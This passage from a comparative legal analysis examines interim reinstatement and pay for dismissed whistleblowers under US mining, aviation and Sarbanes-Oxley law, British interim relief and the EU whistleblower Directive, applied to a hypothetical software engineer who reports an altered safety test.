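If the department finds retaliation, reinstatement continues through the hearing and any appeals. The judge's temporary order reinstating Price and Vacha was still in force almost three and a half years later, when the Eleventh Circuit ruled, and the commission had not finished with their case.

The engineer's reinstatement depends on the department's finding on day 125. If the department finds no retaliation, the judge can end the reinstatement just 17 days after ordering it. If it finds retaliation, the engineer stays on the payroll until at least day 400. The company's own finding about the test, on day 120, does not directly affect the order.

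### Paid to stay away

In many cases the company and the miner agree instead on "economic reinstatement", which the National Law Review explains as the miner receiving wages and benefits but not returning to work while the case continues. Gray's reinstatement became economic nine days after the judge ordered it, and Dunne's was economic from the start.

An agreement to pay a worker who stays away can lead to a full return to work. Riverside Cement, in California, dismissed a worker in April 2014 after he told MSHA about hazards around a dust collector. The company first agreed to pay him while he stayed away, then settled by reinstating him and paying his lost wages, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Most discrimination complaints filed on behalf of miners in 2014*.

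Under economic reinstatement, the company pays the miner but he stays away from work. Both sides normally have to agree to this, although the judge in the 1999 case let the company choose between it and taking the miner back. This arrangement gives the miner an income and spares the company a hostile working relationship. But it weakens one of the Eleventh Circuit's reasons for tolerating mistaken orders, which was that the company still gets the miner's work in return for his wages.

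Crowell & Moring's *Recent Developments in Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under the Mine Act* raises the related objection that a miner at home on full pay has little reason to help schedule a prompt hearing, and that a case can take a year or more. The objection is fair, but companies can partly avoid the problem by refusing the arrangement and putting the miner back to work. The public also loses something under the arrangement, because a miner at home cannot see whether the company has fixed the hazard.

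### How many miners use it

For most of the Act's history, the U.S. Department of Labor rarely applied for temporary reinstatement. It made about seven applications a year from October 1993 to September 2009, then a total of 79 in the next three years, according to its *US Labor Department's MSHA places increased emphasis on miner discrimination complaints* (2012). In 2014 it made 45.

No change in the law explains this rise. The department had begun a campaign to teach miners their rights, and in April 2010 an explosion killed miners at the Upper Big Branch mine. The strongest interim protection in American law had existed for more than thirty years by then, but witnesses told Congress and MSHA that workers at the mine had been reluctant to speak about unsafe conditions because they feared retaliation.

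These numbers are some evidence that there has been no flood of weak claims. In its busiest years, the department made fewer than one application a week nationwide. In fiscal year 2025, 45 of the commission's 2,397 new cases were in the category that includes retaliation, according to FMSHRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). But the department rejects frivolous complaints before it applies, so the number of applications does not show how many weak complaints miners submitted.

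From 2009 to 2012, the U.S. Department of Labor applied for reinstatement 101 times and filed 105 complaints accusing companies of retaliation. It files a complaint only after finding a violation. Although the totals are close, they don't show how many reinstated miners had good cases. They may concern different miners, since someone who was demoted but kept working would not need reinstatement, and the department did not publish the number of orders granted or the final outcomes alongside them.

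Gray's case gives one example of what a claim that the department rejects can cost a company. About ten weeks passed between the judge's order and the department's decision not to proceed. If the reinstatement had ended with that decision, as the Sixth Circuit later said it should have, the company would have paid roughly ten weeks' wages.

### What could carry over to a software company

The Senate committee's main reason for protecting miners was that inspectors cannot enforce safety without help from people who see the work every day. This applies to software engineers too. The committee's other reasons apply less to them. Miners are often in danger themselves, while a faulty software product may endanger only strangers. A well-paid engineer in a large city also has more savings and possible employers than a miner in a remote valley.

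The engineer's pay also makes mistakes more expensive. At the $250,000 a year assumed earlier, thirty-five months of pay comes to about $730,000. For a $1 billion danger, that would raise the threshold in the earlier formula from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 1,400. The case for ending the pay when an independent investigator finds no retaliation would therefore be even stronger in a software statute.

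Mining jobs are also more interchangeable than technology jobs. In 1988 a judge found that a miner's old job had disappeared in a layoff and ordered the company to take him back when a job opened in any of four roles, including roof bolter and shuttle car operator, according to Ezel's *FMSHRC ALJ decision Docket WEVA 89-31-D*. An engineer who tests one product may have no equivalent job elsewhere in the company, and returning to the old one could restore access to the company's most sensitive files. Paid leave without access avoids both problems, so a software statute could allow it to be ordered even if the company and the engineer don't agree to it.

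The institutions would be the hardest part to copy. The Labor Department investigates the miner's complaint and argues the case for the miner, and a specialised tribunal can hear it within days. The department could investigate retaliation at software companies without being able to judge the software, but it would need enough investigators to act quickly and enough available judges to hold the hearings.

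That capacity can easily shrink, as it has in mining. In May 2026 the Trump administration fired one of the commission's members and dozens of its staff, including a judge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026). Two of the three remaining commissioners had terms due to end that August, which would leave too few to decide appeals. In June the Supreme Court ruled that a president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause, according to Newhouse's *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules* (2026). The Eleventh Circuit had accepted the low standard partly because a neutral tribunal applied it, and employers and workers may now be less confident of that neutrality.

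A statute for software could depend less on any one agency by letting workers apply to a judge themselves if the agency has not acted within, say, 30 days. The engineer who complained on day 35 could then apply on day 65 and would have an answer by day 92 if the judge followed the commission's timetable.

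## Aviation, trucking and listed companies in the United States: reinstatement after a first finding

A miner can return to work if their complaint is not frivolous, but most other American safety statutes require OSHA to investigate first and find reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. OSHA then orders preliminary reinstatement, which takes effect immediately and stays in force while the company appeals. Congress set short deadlines for this procedure, but OSHA often misses them by a wide margin. OSHA also rarely finds for the worker, and several federal courts have refused to enforce the orders it does issue.

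### From complaint to order

The model is AIR21, the aviation statute of 2000, whose text appears in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. The table applies AIR21's time limits to the engineer, assuming that the product is an aircraft part and that the engineer again complains on day 35.

| Step | Time limit | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worker complains to the Labor Department | 90 days after the punishment | Day 35 |
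| OSHA investigates and announces its finding, with a reinstatement order if it finds for the worker | 60 days after the complaint | Day 95 |
| Either side objects and asks for a hearing | 30 days after the finding | Day 125 |
| A Labor Department judge holds the hearing | "Expeditiously" | No fixed day |
| The department issues its final order | 120 days after the hearing ends | No fixed day |
| The losing side appeals to a federal court | 60 days after the final order | No fixed day |

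OSHA investigates only if the worker makes a prima facie case, meaning that the alleged facts, if true, would suggest that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company can stop the investigation by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. If it cannot, OSHA hears both sides and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe the complaint has merit.

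When the U.S. Department of Labor finds for the worker, it orders the company to restore the job on the same terms, with back pay and compensation. The company may object, but an objection does not suspend the reinstatement, as the department pointed out when it ordered AirTran Airways to take back a worker in 2012. If nobody asks for a hearing within 30 days, the order becomes final and no court can review it.

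If OSHA kept to these limits, the engineer would be out of work for 65 days. That is less than the 78 days in the mining example, which allowed for a realistic delay.

AIR21 does little to punish dishonest complaints. A worker who complains frivolously or in bad faith may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. The main safeguard is the investigation, an early check that the Hamburg laboratory experiment lacked. The statute also excludes employees who deliberately cause a safety violation on their own initiative, so an engineer who had altered the test could not gain protection by reporting it.

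### What the company must be able to answer first

Forcing a company to take back a worker it has dismissed, before any hearing, may violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take property without due process. Roadway Express, an interstate trucking company, raised that objection to an order under a 1982 statute with a similar procedure. It had dismissed a driver, Jerry Hufstetler, claiming that he had disabled lights on his truck to earn extra pay while he waited for repairs. Hufstetler said the company was punishing him for safety complaints. The Labor Department found reasonable cause to believe him and ordered Roadway to reinstate him, but did not tell the company what its evidence was.

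In *Brock v. Roadway Express, Inc.* (1987), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that a full hearing could wait until after reinstatement. The Labor Department must first tell the company what the worker alleges and the substance of the supporting evidence. The company must also be able to reply in writing and give the investigator its side, including statements from its own witnesses, but it has no right to cross-examine anyone at this stage. Roadway won part of its case because the department had withheld the evidence. Congress later wrote these requirements into AIR21 almost word for word.

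Justice Marshall, in the leading opinion, weighed the company's interest in choosing its staff against the driver's interest in keeping his livelihood and the public's interest in safe roads. If the hearing had to come before reinstatement, only the driver would suffer from the wait. The investigator also has to decide only whether there is reasonable cause, so a judge can decide later which witnesses to believe. This reasoning depends on the judge holding the hearing fairly soon, and Marshall accepted that a long enough delay would itself violate due process.

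Two justices thought the company was entitled to more procedural protection. Justice Brennan argued that when the facts are in dispute, an employer should be able to present testimony and cross-examine witnesses before it has to take a worker back indefinitely. Justice Stevens called it "ludicrous" for the department to plead urgency, since its order had come 14 months after the dismissal and 11 months after the complaint, which left plenty of time for a hearing.

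Stevens had the stronger argument about time, and mining law supports it. The judge in Mark Gray's case heard the miner and the company less than three weeks after the department applied for an order. A quick hearing on a narrow question is fairer to the employer than a long investigation without a hearing, and it can also be faster for the worker. But it requires a judge who is available within days, and the OSHA procedure does not provide one.

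### Listed companies and the exit to court

Congress used the aviation procedure for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. According to OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024), the Act protects employees of listed companies and their contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of securities regulations or fraud against shareholders. Reporting that a product is dangerous is not enough by itself, so an engineer at a listed software company would need to reasonably believe, for example, that someone was using the altered test to deceive investors.

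The Act also lets workers take their case to a federal district court, which decides it afresh, if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint. Car workers can do the same after 210 days. Aviation workers do not have this option and must wait for the department's decision.

The aviation statute's contributing-factor test applies whichever route the worker takes, so *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the case of the bank strategist, matters well beyond banking. The U.S. Supreme Court held that whistleblowers do not have to prove "retaliatory intent" because that requirement would be incompatible with the two-stage test. A worker who had to prove a hostile motive would be carrying part of the employer's burden. Under this rule, a manager who dismisses an engineer because the engineer's report upset a customer has retaliated, even if the manager likes the engineer.

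Going to court can be expensive, however. When the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict in 2025, he lost his damages and the $1.77 million that UBS would have had to pay towards his legal bills, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025).

### When the company ignores the order

Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch analysed oil reserves for Exxon Mobil. In 2019 they objected internally that the company's earnings statement overvalued production from one region by about $20 billion. The following year *The Wall Street Journal* published an article about the projections, citing unnamed current and former employees, and within three months Exxon had fired both analysts. They complained to the Labor Department in February 2021. The department took 20 months to order their reinstatement, and Exxon refused to comply.

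The two analysts asked a federal court in New Jersey to enforce the order, but in April 2023 the court ruled that it had no power to do so. In *New Jersey Federal District Court Judge Concludes It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that represents employers, describes the decision as part of a "growing chorus" of similar rulings.

The dispute is about cross-references in AIR21. Paragraph 2 of the procedure deals with preliminary orders and paragraph 3 with final ones. The clauses that let the department or the worker sue a company that disobeys an order mention only orders "issued under paragraph (3)". The clause that lets the FAA impose a civil penalty has the same limit. Read literally, these clauses let nobody enforce a preliminary order.

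The Department of Labor (2023) argued for a broader reading in a brief supporting the analysts. It said that Congress had barred objections from suspending reinstatement, and that this rule achieves little if a company can ignore the order without consequence. The analysts added that a preliminary order should count as an order under paragraph 3 because it provides the relief that paragraph prescribes.

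Appeals courts have not settled whether courts can enforce preliminary reinstatement orders. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), one Second Circuit judge thought they could not, another thought they could, and the third declined to answer. The Third Circuit also left the question open in *Lindsey Gulden v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2024). While their appeal was pending, Gulden and Burch moved their complaint to federal court after more than three years at the Labor Department, which then closed its own case. Two of the three judges held that this ended the reinstatement order, so there was nothing left to enforce. Exxon had by then disobeyed the order for more than 600 days.

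Judge Freeman, dissenting, did not think leaving the agency necessarily ended the order, because the department had never withdrawn its finding. She would still have ruled against the analysts on enforcement. She reasoned that Congress could sensibly have let courts enforce only final orders, because those require proof after a hearing, while a preliminary order requires only reasonable cause after an investigation. She accepted that enforcing both would serve the law's purpose better.

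Freeman's reading fits the text, but the result is bad. A worker whose employer ignores a preliminary order can keep the case at the agency, with an order that courts may not enforce, or go to court and, at least in the Third Circuit, lose the order. The order still has some value because the company will owe more back pay if it eventually loses, but that does little to cover the worker's expenses in the meantime. Whistleblower Network News, which campaigns for whistleblowers, calls the gap a drafting oversight and wants Congress to extend the enforcement clauses to preliminary orders. A new statute for software could avoid the problem by stating that courts can enforce these orders.

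### Security risks and pay without return

An employer may have a real reason to keep a worker away from its systems. Under the aviation rules, OSHA will not order preliminary reinstatement if the company establishes that the worker is a security risk, even if the company learned of the risk only after the dismissal. The engineer's company, which cited "mishandling information", would probably rely on this exception.

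The department took a different approach under Sarbanes-Oxley. Its earlier rules contained the same exception, but the department refused to restore it in the final 2015 rules and said it would judge reinstatement case by case, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Sarbanes-Oxley Act Whistleblower Retaliation Regulations Issued*. The National Law Review says the department can instead order economic reinstatement, which in mining normally requires both sides to agree.

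The Sarbanes-Oxley rule would suit a software company better than the aviation exception. The company can keep the worker out of its files but may still have to pay their wages, which is close to paid leave without access. Under the aviation rule, a company that shows that the worker is a security risk avoids the whole interim remedy, including the pay, even if the evidence of retaliation is strong.

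### How long it takes and who wins

Judge Freeman described the 60-day limit for a first finding as apparently "aspirational". The Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* summarises a trucking case in which a driver complained in November 2024 and OSHA rejected the complaint ten months later.

Robert Gordon, a tugboat captain, waited almost twice as long. His employer, a subsidiary of Centerline Logistics, dismissed him in March 2022, saying he had done unauthorised welding above the tug's fuel tanks while the tug was connected to a loaded oil barge. That September, Gordon filed a complaint under a statute for seamen with a similar procedure, alleging that the company had dismissed him for reporting safety violations to the Coast Guard. OSHA ordered his reinstatement in May 2024, and the company objected a month later. The judge scheduled a hearing for July 2025, then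 moved it to March 2026 and again to October 2026, according to Law.co's *Centerline Logistics Corp. v. United States Department of Labor* (2026).

Such delay is unfair to both sides. Gordon spent more than two years out of work before he got a reinstatement order. If the company's account is right, the order required it to put a reckless captain back on a boat loaded with fuel, more than two years before any judge would hear its witnesses. That is hard to reconcile with Marshall's reason for letting the hearing wait.

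In the best-known aviation case, John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed a retaliation complaint in 2017 that was still unresolved when he died in 2024. He could not have moved it to federal court when the agency process dragged on, because the aviation statute does not allow this.

Across all 25 statutes, the average open investigation was 151 days old in fiscal year 2025, down from 187 the year before, according to OSHA's budget request for 2027. The agency credits the drop to special teams that worked through the oldest cases. But the figure measures only how long open cases have waited so far, and many will wait much longer. OSHA's target for 2026 is an average of 260 days, more than four times the aviation limit for finishing an investigation.

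Staffing explains some of this. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the whistleblower programme shrank from 145 full-time employees in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new cases rose from an average of 3,027 a year between 2018 and 2023 to 3,352 in 2025. The budget request proposes moving 38 of those posts to a new Office of Civil Rights, along with responsibility for every statute except the Occupational Safety and Health Act. OSHA argues that the other statutes have slowed its work on workplace safety. Aviation and Sarbanes-Oxley cases would go to the new office, which would have about a third of the staff for about 30 percent of the complaints, so the move would not obviously make them faster.

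OSHA's tables of outcomes show how seldom a worker gets far enough for preliminary reinstatement. These are the totals for fiscal years 2018 to 2023:

| Statute | Complaints decided | Found for the worker | Settled | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking | 1,946 | 27 (1%) | 436 (22%) | 1,226 (63%) |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 (1%) | 156 (19%) | 466 (58%) |
| Aviation | 484 | 13 (3%) | 81 (17%) | 330 (68%) |
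| Cars and consumer products | 58 | 0 | 11 (19%) | 36 (62%) |

In the remaining cases, the worker withdrew the complaint or went to court. The tables do not count preliminary reinstatement orders. But an order requires a finding for the worker, and there were only 49 such findings under these statutes in six years. In mining, a much smaller industry, the Labor Department applied for temporary reinstatement about twice that many times in one three-year period.

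GAO found that workers also got a favourable outcome in only a minority of the cases closed earlier, in fiscal year 2007. At that time, appeals to the department's judges took about nine months on average, and a further appeal to its review board could take more than five years.

Companies have good reason to settle strong complaints, which removes them from the first column, so the roughly 99 percent of complaints outside that column were not necessarily baseless. About one complaint in five ended in a settlement. However, a settlement may bring money without the job, and a worker who has gone months without wages is in a poor position to hold out for more. Some workers do win outright. In January 2026, Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Orders Reinstatement After Retaliation Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described an order requiring a Texas trucking company to reinstate a driver who had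 raised vehicle safety issues and to pay more than $100,000.

Employers have also begun to challenge the department's judges. In December 2025 a federal judge in Texas stopped the department from continuing a whistleblower case against the gas company Kinder Morgan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Department Blocked From Adjudicating Whistleblower Case* (2025). He thought the company would probably succeed in showing that the judges' legal protection from removal by the president is unconstitutional. Centerline made a similar argument in Washington, D.C., and also claimed a right to a jury. In August 2026 the court there refused to halt Gordon's case, because the company had waited more than two years to sue and had not shown that the proceeding would cause it irreparable harm. Until higher courts resolve the issue, employers may be able to further delay hearings that are already late.

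### Which technology products these laws reach

Whether the engineer has any of these rights depends on what the employer makes. The next table uses OSHA's chart and assumes the engineer was dismissed on day 30 and complained on day 35.

| Engineer's employer | Last day to complain | Earliest day to go to court | Preliminary reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft manufacturer or supplier | Day 120 | Never | Yes |
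| Car maker, parts supplier or dealership | Day 210 | Day 245 | Yes |
| Maker, importer or seller of consumer products | Day 210 | Day 245, or sooner if OSHA has ruled | Yes |
| Nuclear licensee or contractor | Day 210 | Day 400 | No |
| Listed company, if the report concerns fraud | Day 210 | Day 215 | Yes |
| Unlisted company selling only software | No specific statute | – | – |

Similar statutes cover railways, pipelines, public transport and food companies, and all provide for preliminary reinstatement. The food statute protects reports about breaches of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That Act also governs medical devices, but the food statute covers only companies that handle food, so it does not protect an engineer who reports a faulty insulin pump.

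Software can fall under these laws when it is part of a physical product. An engineer at a car maker who reports a defect in the braking software is reporting a motor vehicle defect. An engineer at a company that sells a chatbot or a coding assistant would struggle to qualify for protection, because the consumer-product statute protects reports of apparent violations of product safety law, and there may be no safety rule for a new kind of software. A pending federal bill would extend this procedure to AI workers.

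Workers have rarely used even the statutes for cars and consumer products. OSHA received only 43 complaints under the two statutes in six years and, as the outcome table shows, did not find in favor of any worker. Both industries employ large numbers of people, so the most likely explanations are that few workers know about these laws or few expect them to help. If either is true, legislators who only copy the procedure for software may get similar results.

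Under the statutory timetable, OSHA would issue an order for the engineer at an aircraft supplier on day 95. If OSHA took as long as it did in the cases of the truck driver, Gordon, and the Exxon analysts, its first finding would come between day 340 and day 640. The ruling on day 400 in the original example is therefore more likely to be this first finding than the end of the case. By the time preliminary reinstatement began, the engineer would have been out of work for 370 days and would have received nothing in the meantime.

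At a salary of $250,000 a year, the company would owe about $253,000 in back pay by then if it lost, so the delay would not save it any wages, but the engineer would have gone without that pay during the dispute. The company could also still object, ignore the order and wait for a hearing. At a listed company, the engineer could have gone to court on day 215, before OSHA had ruled, and so would have had no reinstatement order to give up by doing so.

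## Britain: pay that continues until the tribunal decides

No specific American statute covers an engineer at an unlisted company that sells only software, but that engineer would have a claim in Britain. The Employment Rights Act 1996 applies across industries and protects workers who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if the danger breaks no rule, or that someone has deliberately concealed such a danger. If the company dismisses an employee for such a report, the employee can ask an employment tribunal for "interim relief", an order that usually keeps the pay coming until the tribunal decides the case.

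Few employees get an order that continues their pay until the tribunal decides. They have seven days to apply, and must then convince a judge at a short hearing that they have a much better than even chance of winning.

Parliament created interim relief in 1975 for union activists. *Interim relief*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, explains that an employer could defeat an organising campaign by dismissing its leaders, since any compensation would come long after the campaign had collapsed. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 extended the remedy to whistleblowers.

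### Seven days to apply

The rules are in sections 128 to 132 of the Act, under the heading *Interim relief*. The seven days run from the date the employment ends, so the engineer, dismissed on day 30, must file by the end of day 37. In the claim form, the engineer has to allege unfair dismissal, give the report as the only or main reason for the dismissal, and ask for interim relief.

| Step | Time limit | In the example |
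|---|---|---|
| Engineer files the claim and the application | 7 days after the dismissal | Day 37 |
| Tribunal notifies the company | At least 7 days before the hearing | Day 38 |
| Judge hears the application | "As soon as practicable" | Day 45 at the earliest |
| Tribunal decides the claim | None | Day 400 |

In June 2026 the presidents of the Employment Tribunals issued guidance, *Applications for interim relief*, which describes an easy mistake to make on the claim form. Employees who claim unfair dismissal normally need a certificate from Acas, the public conciliation service, before they can file. Those who want interim relief can tick a box to skip this step, but ticking it does not count as applying for the relief.

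If the engineer files on day 38, the tribunal cannot consider the application, whatever the reason for the delay. If the engineer also ticked the box instead of getting a certificate, the tribunal will reject the whole form. The engineer could then go to Acas and file an ordinary claim, but would get no interim pay, however strong the case. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the time limit for most claims is six months for dismissals on or after 1 October 2026, which would give the engineer until about day 210.

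The short deadline is hard to justify. An order covers pay from the date of dismissal, so giving workers longer to apply would not increase what the employer pays. Early notice may help an employer that is willing to take the worker back and has not yet filled the job, but a one-month deadline would serve that purpose almost as well.

### A decision on the papers

The judge normally hears the application by video in no more than three hours. The presidents expect the judge to spend an hour reading, hear each side for half an hour, and take an hour to decide and give reasons. Witnesses very rarely give evidence. The judge only assesses how the case looks on the documents, chiefly the worker's report and the dismissal letter, and makes no findings of fact.

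This makes the procedure quick, but a judge cannot work out in an hour whether someone altered a complicated software test. According to a summary published by BAILII (2010), a free legal database, the Employment Appeal Tribunal has held that judges may not restrict interim relief to simple factual disputes. In practice, though, an engineer would need a case that a non-specialist can follow from a few pages. The hearing is also public, and the engineer's report may contain technical details the company wants to keep secret.

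A judge must still look at the evidence. In November 2025 a hotel dismissed a worker who said he had warned it that evening about fire doors left open. The hotel denied that he had warned it and said it had decided three days earlier to dismiss him. The tribunal refused relief, but on appeal a judge sent the case back because the tribunal had not assessed his chances of winning, according to Employment Cases Update's *Duffy v BXTR 3 LTD t/a House of Gods* (2026).

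### What "likely" means

The Act requires the judge to find it "likely" that the worker will win. In *Taplin v C Shippam Ltd* (1978), a union case, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took this to mean a "pretty good chance" of success. It rejected a "reasonable prospect" as too low a standard and declined to give a percentage.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal clarified the standard in *Ministry of Justice v Sarfraz* (2011). Shahzad Sarfraz was a legal adviser at a magistrates' court, and his managers had criticised his work. In December 2009 he submitted a 23-page grievance alleging harassment and discrimination. The court suspended him within a week and dismissed him the following October, partly for making "unwarranted allegations". An employment judge granted interim relief. Mr Justice Underhill overturned the order, explaining that "likely" means significantly more than a 51 percent chance.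 He conceded that a critic might find it hard to distinguish a "pretty good" chance from a "reasonable" one.

Underhill listed five things that Sarfraz had to be likely to prove. He had made a disclosure, he believed it showed wrongdoing, the belief was reasonable, he acted in good faith, and the disclosure was the main reason for his dismissal. The employment judge had accepted that Sarfraz sincerely felt wronged, but had not asked whether his belief was reasonable. Underhill thought a tribunal would probably find that it was not, largely because an internal investigation had rejected all his complaints. (The presidents' current list has no good-faith condition, but the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.)

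A worker with a 90 percent chance of proving each of five independent points has only a 59 percent chance of proving them all. That is better than even, but probably not "pretty good". A dispute about employment status adds another point, which matters in an industry that uses many contractors. In *Hancock v Ter-Berg*, as summarised by BAILII, a tribunal required a claimant to show that he was likely to prove he was an employee.

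The American tests are much easier to meet. A miner's complaint need only appear to have merit, and a worker can meet OSHA's reasonable-cause test without showing that they will probably win. British law is also stricter about causation, because the report must be the sole or principal reason for the dismissal, not just a contributing factor. If the company checked the engineer's file access because of the report and found a real breach, it could argue that the breach was the principal reason.

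One argument in *Taplin* for a high standard doesn't apply to whistleblowers. The union member in that case needed a union official's certificate that there were reasonable grounds for the claim, and the tribunal reasoned that "likely" must mean more than reasonable grounds. Whistleblowers need no such certificate, but later judges have kept the standard for them, and the presidents defend it because of how much an order can cost the employer.

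### Whether the engineer would get an order

The engineer would probably fail on the facts given so far. When an employer gives an apparently good reason for the dismissal that is unrelated to the report, such as "mishandling information", the presidents expect the question to wait for the full hearing unless the worker has clear evidence that the reason is false. The suspension ten days after the report would help the engineer, because the employment judge relied partly on timing in finding the cause of Sarfraz's dismissal, and Underhill let that finding stand. But the charges against Sarfraz had also referred directly to his complaints.

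The Employment Tribunals case *Mohammed Khan v Elutions Ltd* shows the kind of evidence that succeeds. In March 2025 Khan, an engineer at the company, told the tax authority that it was paying him less than the minimum wage and had missed pension contributions. On 1 April the company cut off his access to its systems. It later wrote that it was "concerned about what action he may now take against it", and mentioned his report to the tax authority among its reasons. It then failed to pay his August salary, and he resigned in September and applied for relief. The judge found it likely that Khan would show that the company had retaliated and that his resignation amounted to a dismissal. The company had admitted underpaying him, and its letter linked the loss of access to his report.

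An employer that excludes a whistleblower on security grounds therefore has to describe the risk carefully. If its only evidence of danger is that the worker went to the authorities, the worker can use that explanation to prove their case.

The same test could favour a company that investigates itself before it dismisses anyone. In Sarfraz's case the internal investigation was complete by the time of the dismissal, and Underhill expected a tribunal to give it considerable weight. The engineer's company does not finish its inquiry until day 120, so it would probably have no findings from it to present at the hearing.

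### Pay without the job

If the judge grants relief, the tribunal asks the company whether it will take the worker back in the old job or, failing that, in another on terms no worse. If the company refuses both, or doesn't attend, the tribunal must order the contract to continue for the purposes of pay, pension and other benefits, though the worker does no work and has no right to enter the building. A worker who unreasonably refuses the other job gets no such order.

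Penningtons Manches Cooper reports that most employers refuse to take the worker back, as Elutions did. In *Steer v Stormsure* (2021), a judge described the continued pay as a "financial cushion". British law therefore offers something very close to paid leave without access, and the company can insist on it, whereas an American miner can win an order to return to work.

A worker also has a clearer way to enforce the order than many American whistleblowers do. If the company doesn't pay, the tribunal can determine how much it owes. If the company breaks an order to take the worker back, the tribunal must order the pay to continue and award the worker compensation.

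In *Sarfraz*, the judge issued the order 35 days after the dismissal. Khan waited almost three months for one. On that timing, the engineer would get an order between about day 65 and day 117, with pay backdated to day 30. The engineer would have to live on savings until the order was made.

### Who pays if the worker loses

The employer bears the cost of this pay even if the claim fails. Nothing in sections 128 to 132 requires the worker to repay the money, and *EAT ruling spurs renewed focus on interim relief*, by the law firm Mills & Reeve, confirms that the worker keeps it. Either side can ask the tribunal to change or cancel the order if circumstances change. The engineer's company might try this after day 120 if its inquiry found the test sound. That finding should not settle the matter, because British law also protects workers whose concerns were reasonable but mistaken.

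Slow tribunals make the rule much more expensive. Sarfraz's full hearing was due about six months after his dismissal. Penningtons Manches Cooper now reports hearings listed for 2030, with some claimants waiting four years. At $250,000 a year, a four-year order would cost the engineer's company about $1 million. For a $1 billion danger, this would raise the threshold in the earlier formula from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,000.

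The firm objects, as lawyers have in mining, that a worker on full pay has no reason to hurry. But it also says that without such an order, delay has emboldened some employers in settlement talks. In both cases, the backlog helps one side regardless of the merits.

The length of the order also helps keep the bar high. In American mines, the pay can stop within weeks if the Labor Department finds no retaliation. Britain has no agency that investigates the retaliation complaint in the meantime, so a judge who grants relief after a three-hour hearing may be committing the employer to years of wages. Judges therefore want to be nearly certain first. A British judge could more reasonably accept weaker evidence if the order lasted, for example, six months and the worker then had to justify an extension.

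### From twenty a year to twenty a month

Applications for interim relief used to be rare, and orders rarer still, as Outer Temple Chambers' *Interim relief in the Employment Tribunal* (2020) noted. The presidents estimate that the tribunals once received perhaps 20 applications a year across Great Britain. Most offices now receive about that many every month. Just five such offices would receive 1,200 a year, sixty times the old total.

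Penningtons Manches Cooper reports that published decisions have only roughly trebled since 2023, and notes that these exclude cases settled before a hearing. The presidents give no success rate but write that most applications fail. Whistleblowers seldom win at a full hearing either. Paterson's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review* reports that only about 4 percent of whistleblowing claims succeed at tribunal.

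The backlog probably explains part of the surge, because an order pays the applicant for longer when the case takes longer. The presidents also see signs that many applicants use AI to write their applications, which are often too long and miss the main point. Tribunals postpone other hearings to hear these applications, so weak ones lengthen the delays that make interim relief attractive.

This is better evidence of a flood of claims than anything from the American mines, even though the British test is far harder to meet. The most likely reason is that the Labor Department screens miners' complaints before a judge sees them, whereas British workers apply directly to the tribunal. A software statute that let workers go straight to a judge would need its own way to screen claims, such as a strict page limit and quick refusal, without a hearing, of claims with no evidence linking the report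 to the dismissal.

### Suspended workers and proposed reforms

Interim relief is available only after a dismissal, so the engineer could not apply while suspended between day 10 and day 30. During the five months Khan was locked out before he resigned, he could bring an ordinary retaliation claim but could not seek interim relief. A worker who resigns to apply takes a serious risk, because the application will fail unless the judge thinks the resignation is likely to count as a dismissal. EU law is broader and requires member states to provide interim relief against retaliation more generally.

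The British government has known about some of these problems for several years. It commissioned the accountancy firm Grant Thornton to study the whistleblowing laws and published the research in July 2025. Irwin Mitchell's *How effective is the law at protecting whistleblowers?* includes the criticism that time limits can prevent workers from getting interim relief. The Department for Business and Trade's *Appendices A to K* include a suggestion for an independent body that would investigate retaliation and could fine employers.

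That month, members of the House of Lords debated an amendment to create an Office of the Whistleblower with the power to seek interim relief orders itself, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025). Depending on its staffing, the office might have provided the screening that the tribunals lack. The change that took effect in April 2026 was much narrower. CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes* explains that reports of sexual harassment now count as protected disclosures.

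In October 2026 the government opened a wider consultation, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), which runs until 8 January 2027. Osborne Clarke reports that the government is considering doubling the deadline for interim relief to 14 days and clarifying whether the law adequately covers risks from AI. The government has set no date for any change. With a 14-day limit, the engineer could apply until day 44 but would still need clear evidence that "mishandling information" was a pretext.

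## The European Union: interim relief and a staged route to the public

Dismissed engineers in Britain can keep their pay only if they have a strong case that their report was the main reason for the dismissal. In the European Union, courts must presume that the company retaliated unless it proves that it had good grounds. This rule comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets the minimum protection that every member state's whistleblower law must provide. States had until 17 December 2021 to pass such laws.

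The Directive also requires member states to offer interim relief, but it leaves nearly all the details to them. It is far more precise about when a worker may tell the press about a danger.

### Who can report, and what

The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, transport, nuclear safety, public health, consumer protection and network security. Conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose also counts as a breach. The Directive also covers reports of breaches that are very likely to happen and of attempts to conceal breaches, so a report of an altered safety test would probably qualify if EU law governed the product. The Directive does not help where no EU rule applies, whereas British law would still protect a report that someone's safety was in danger.

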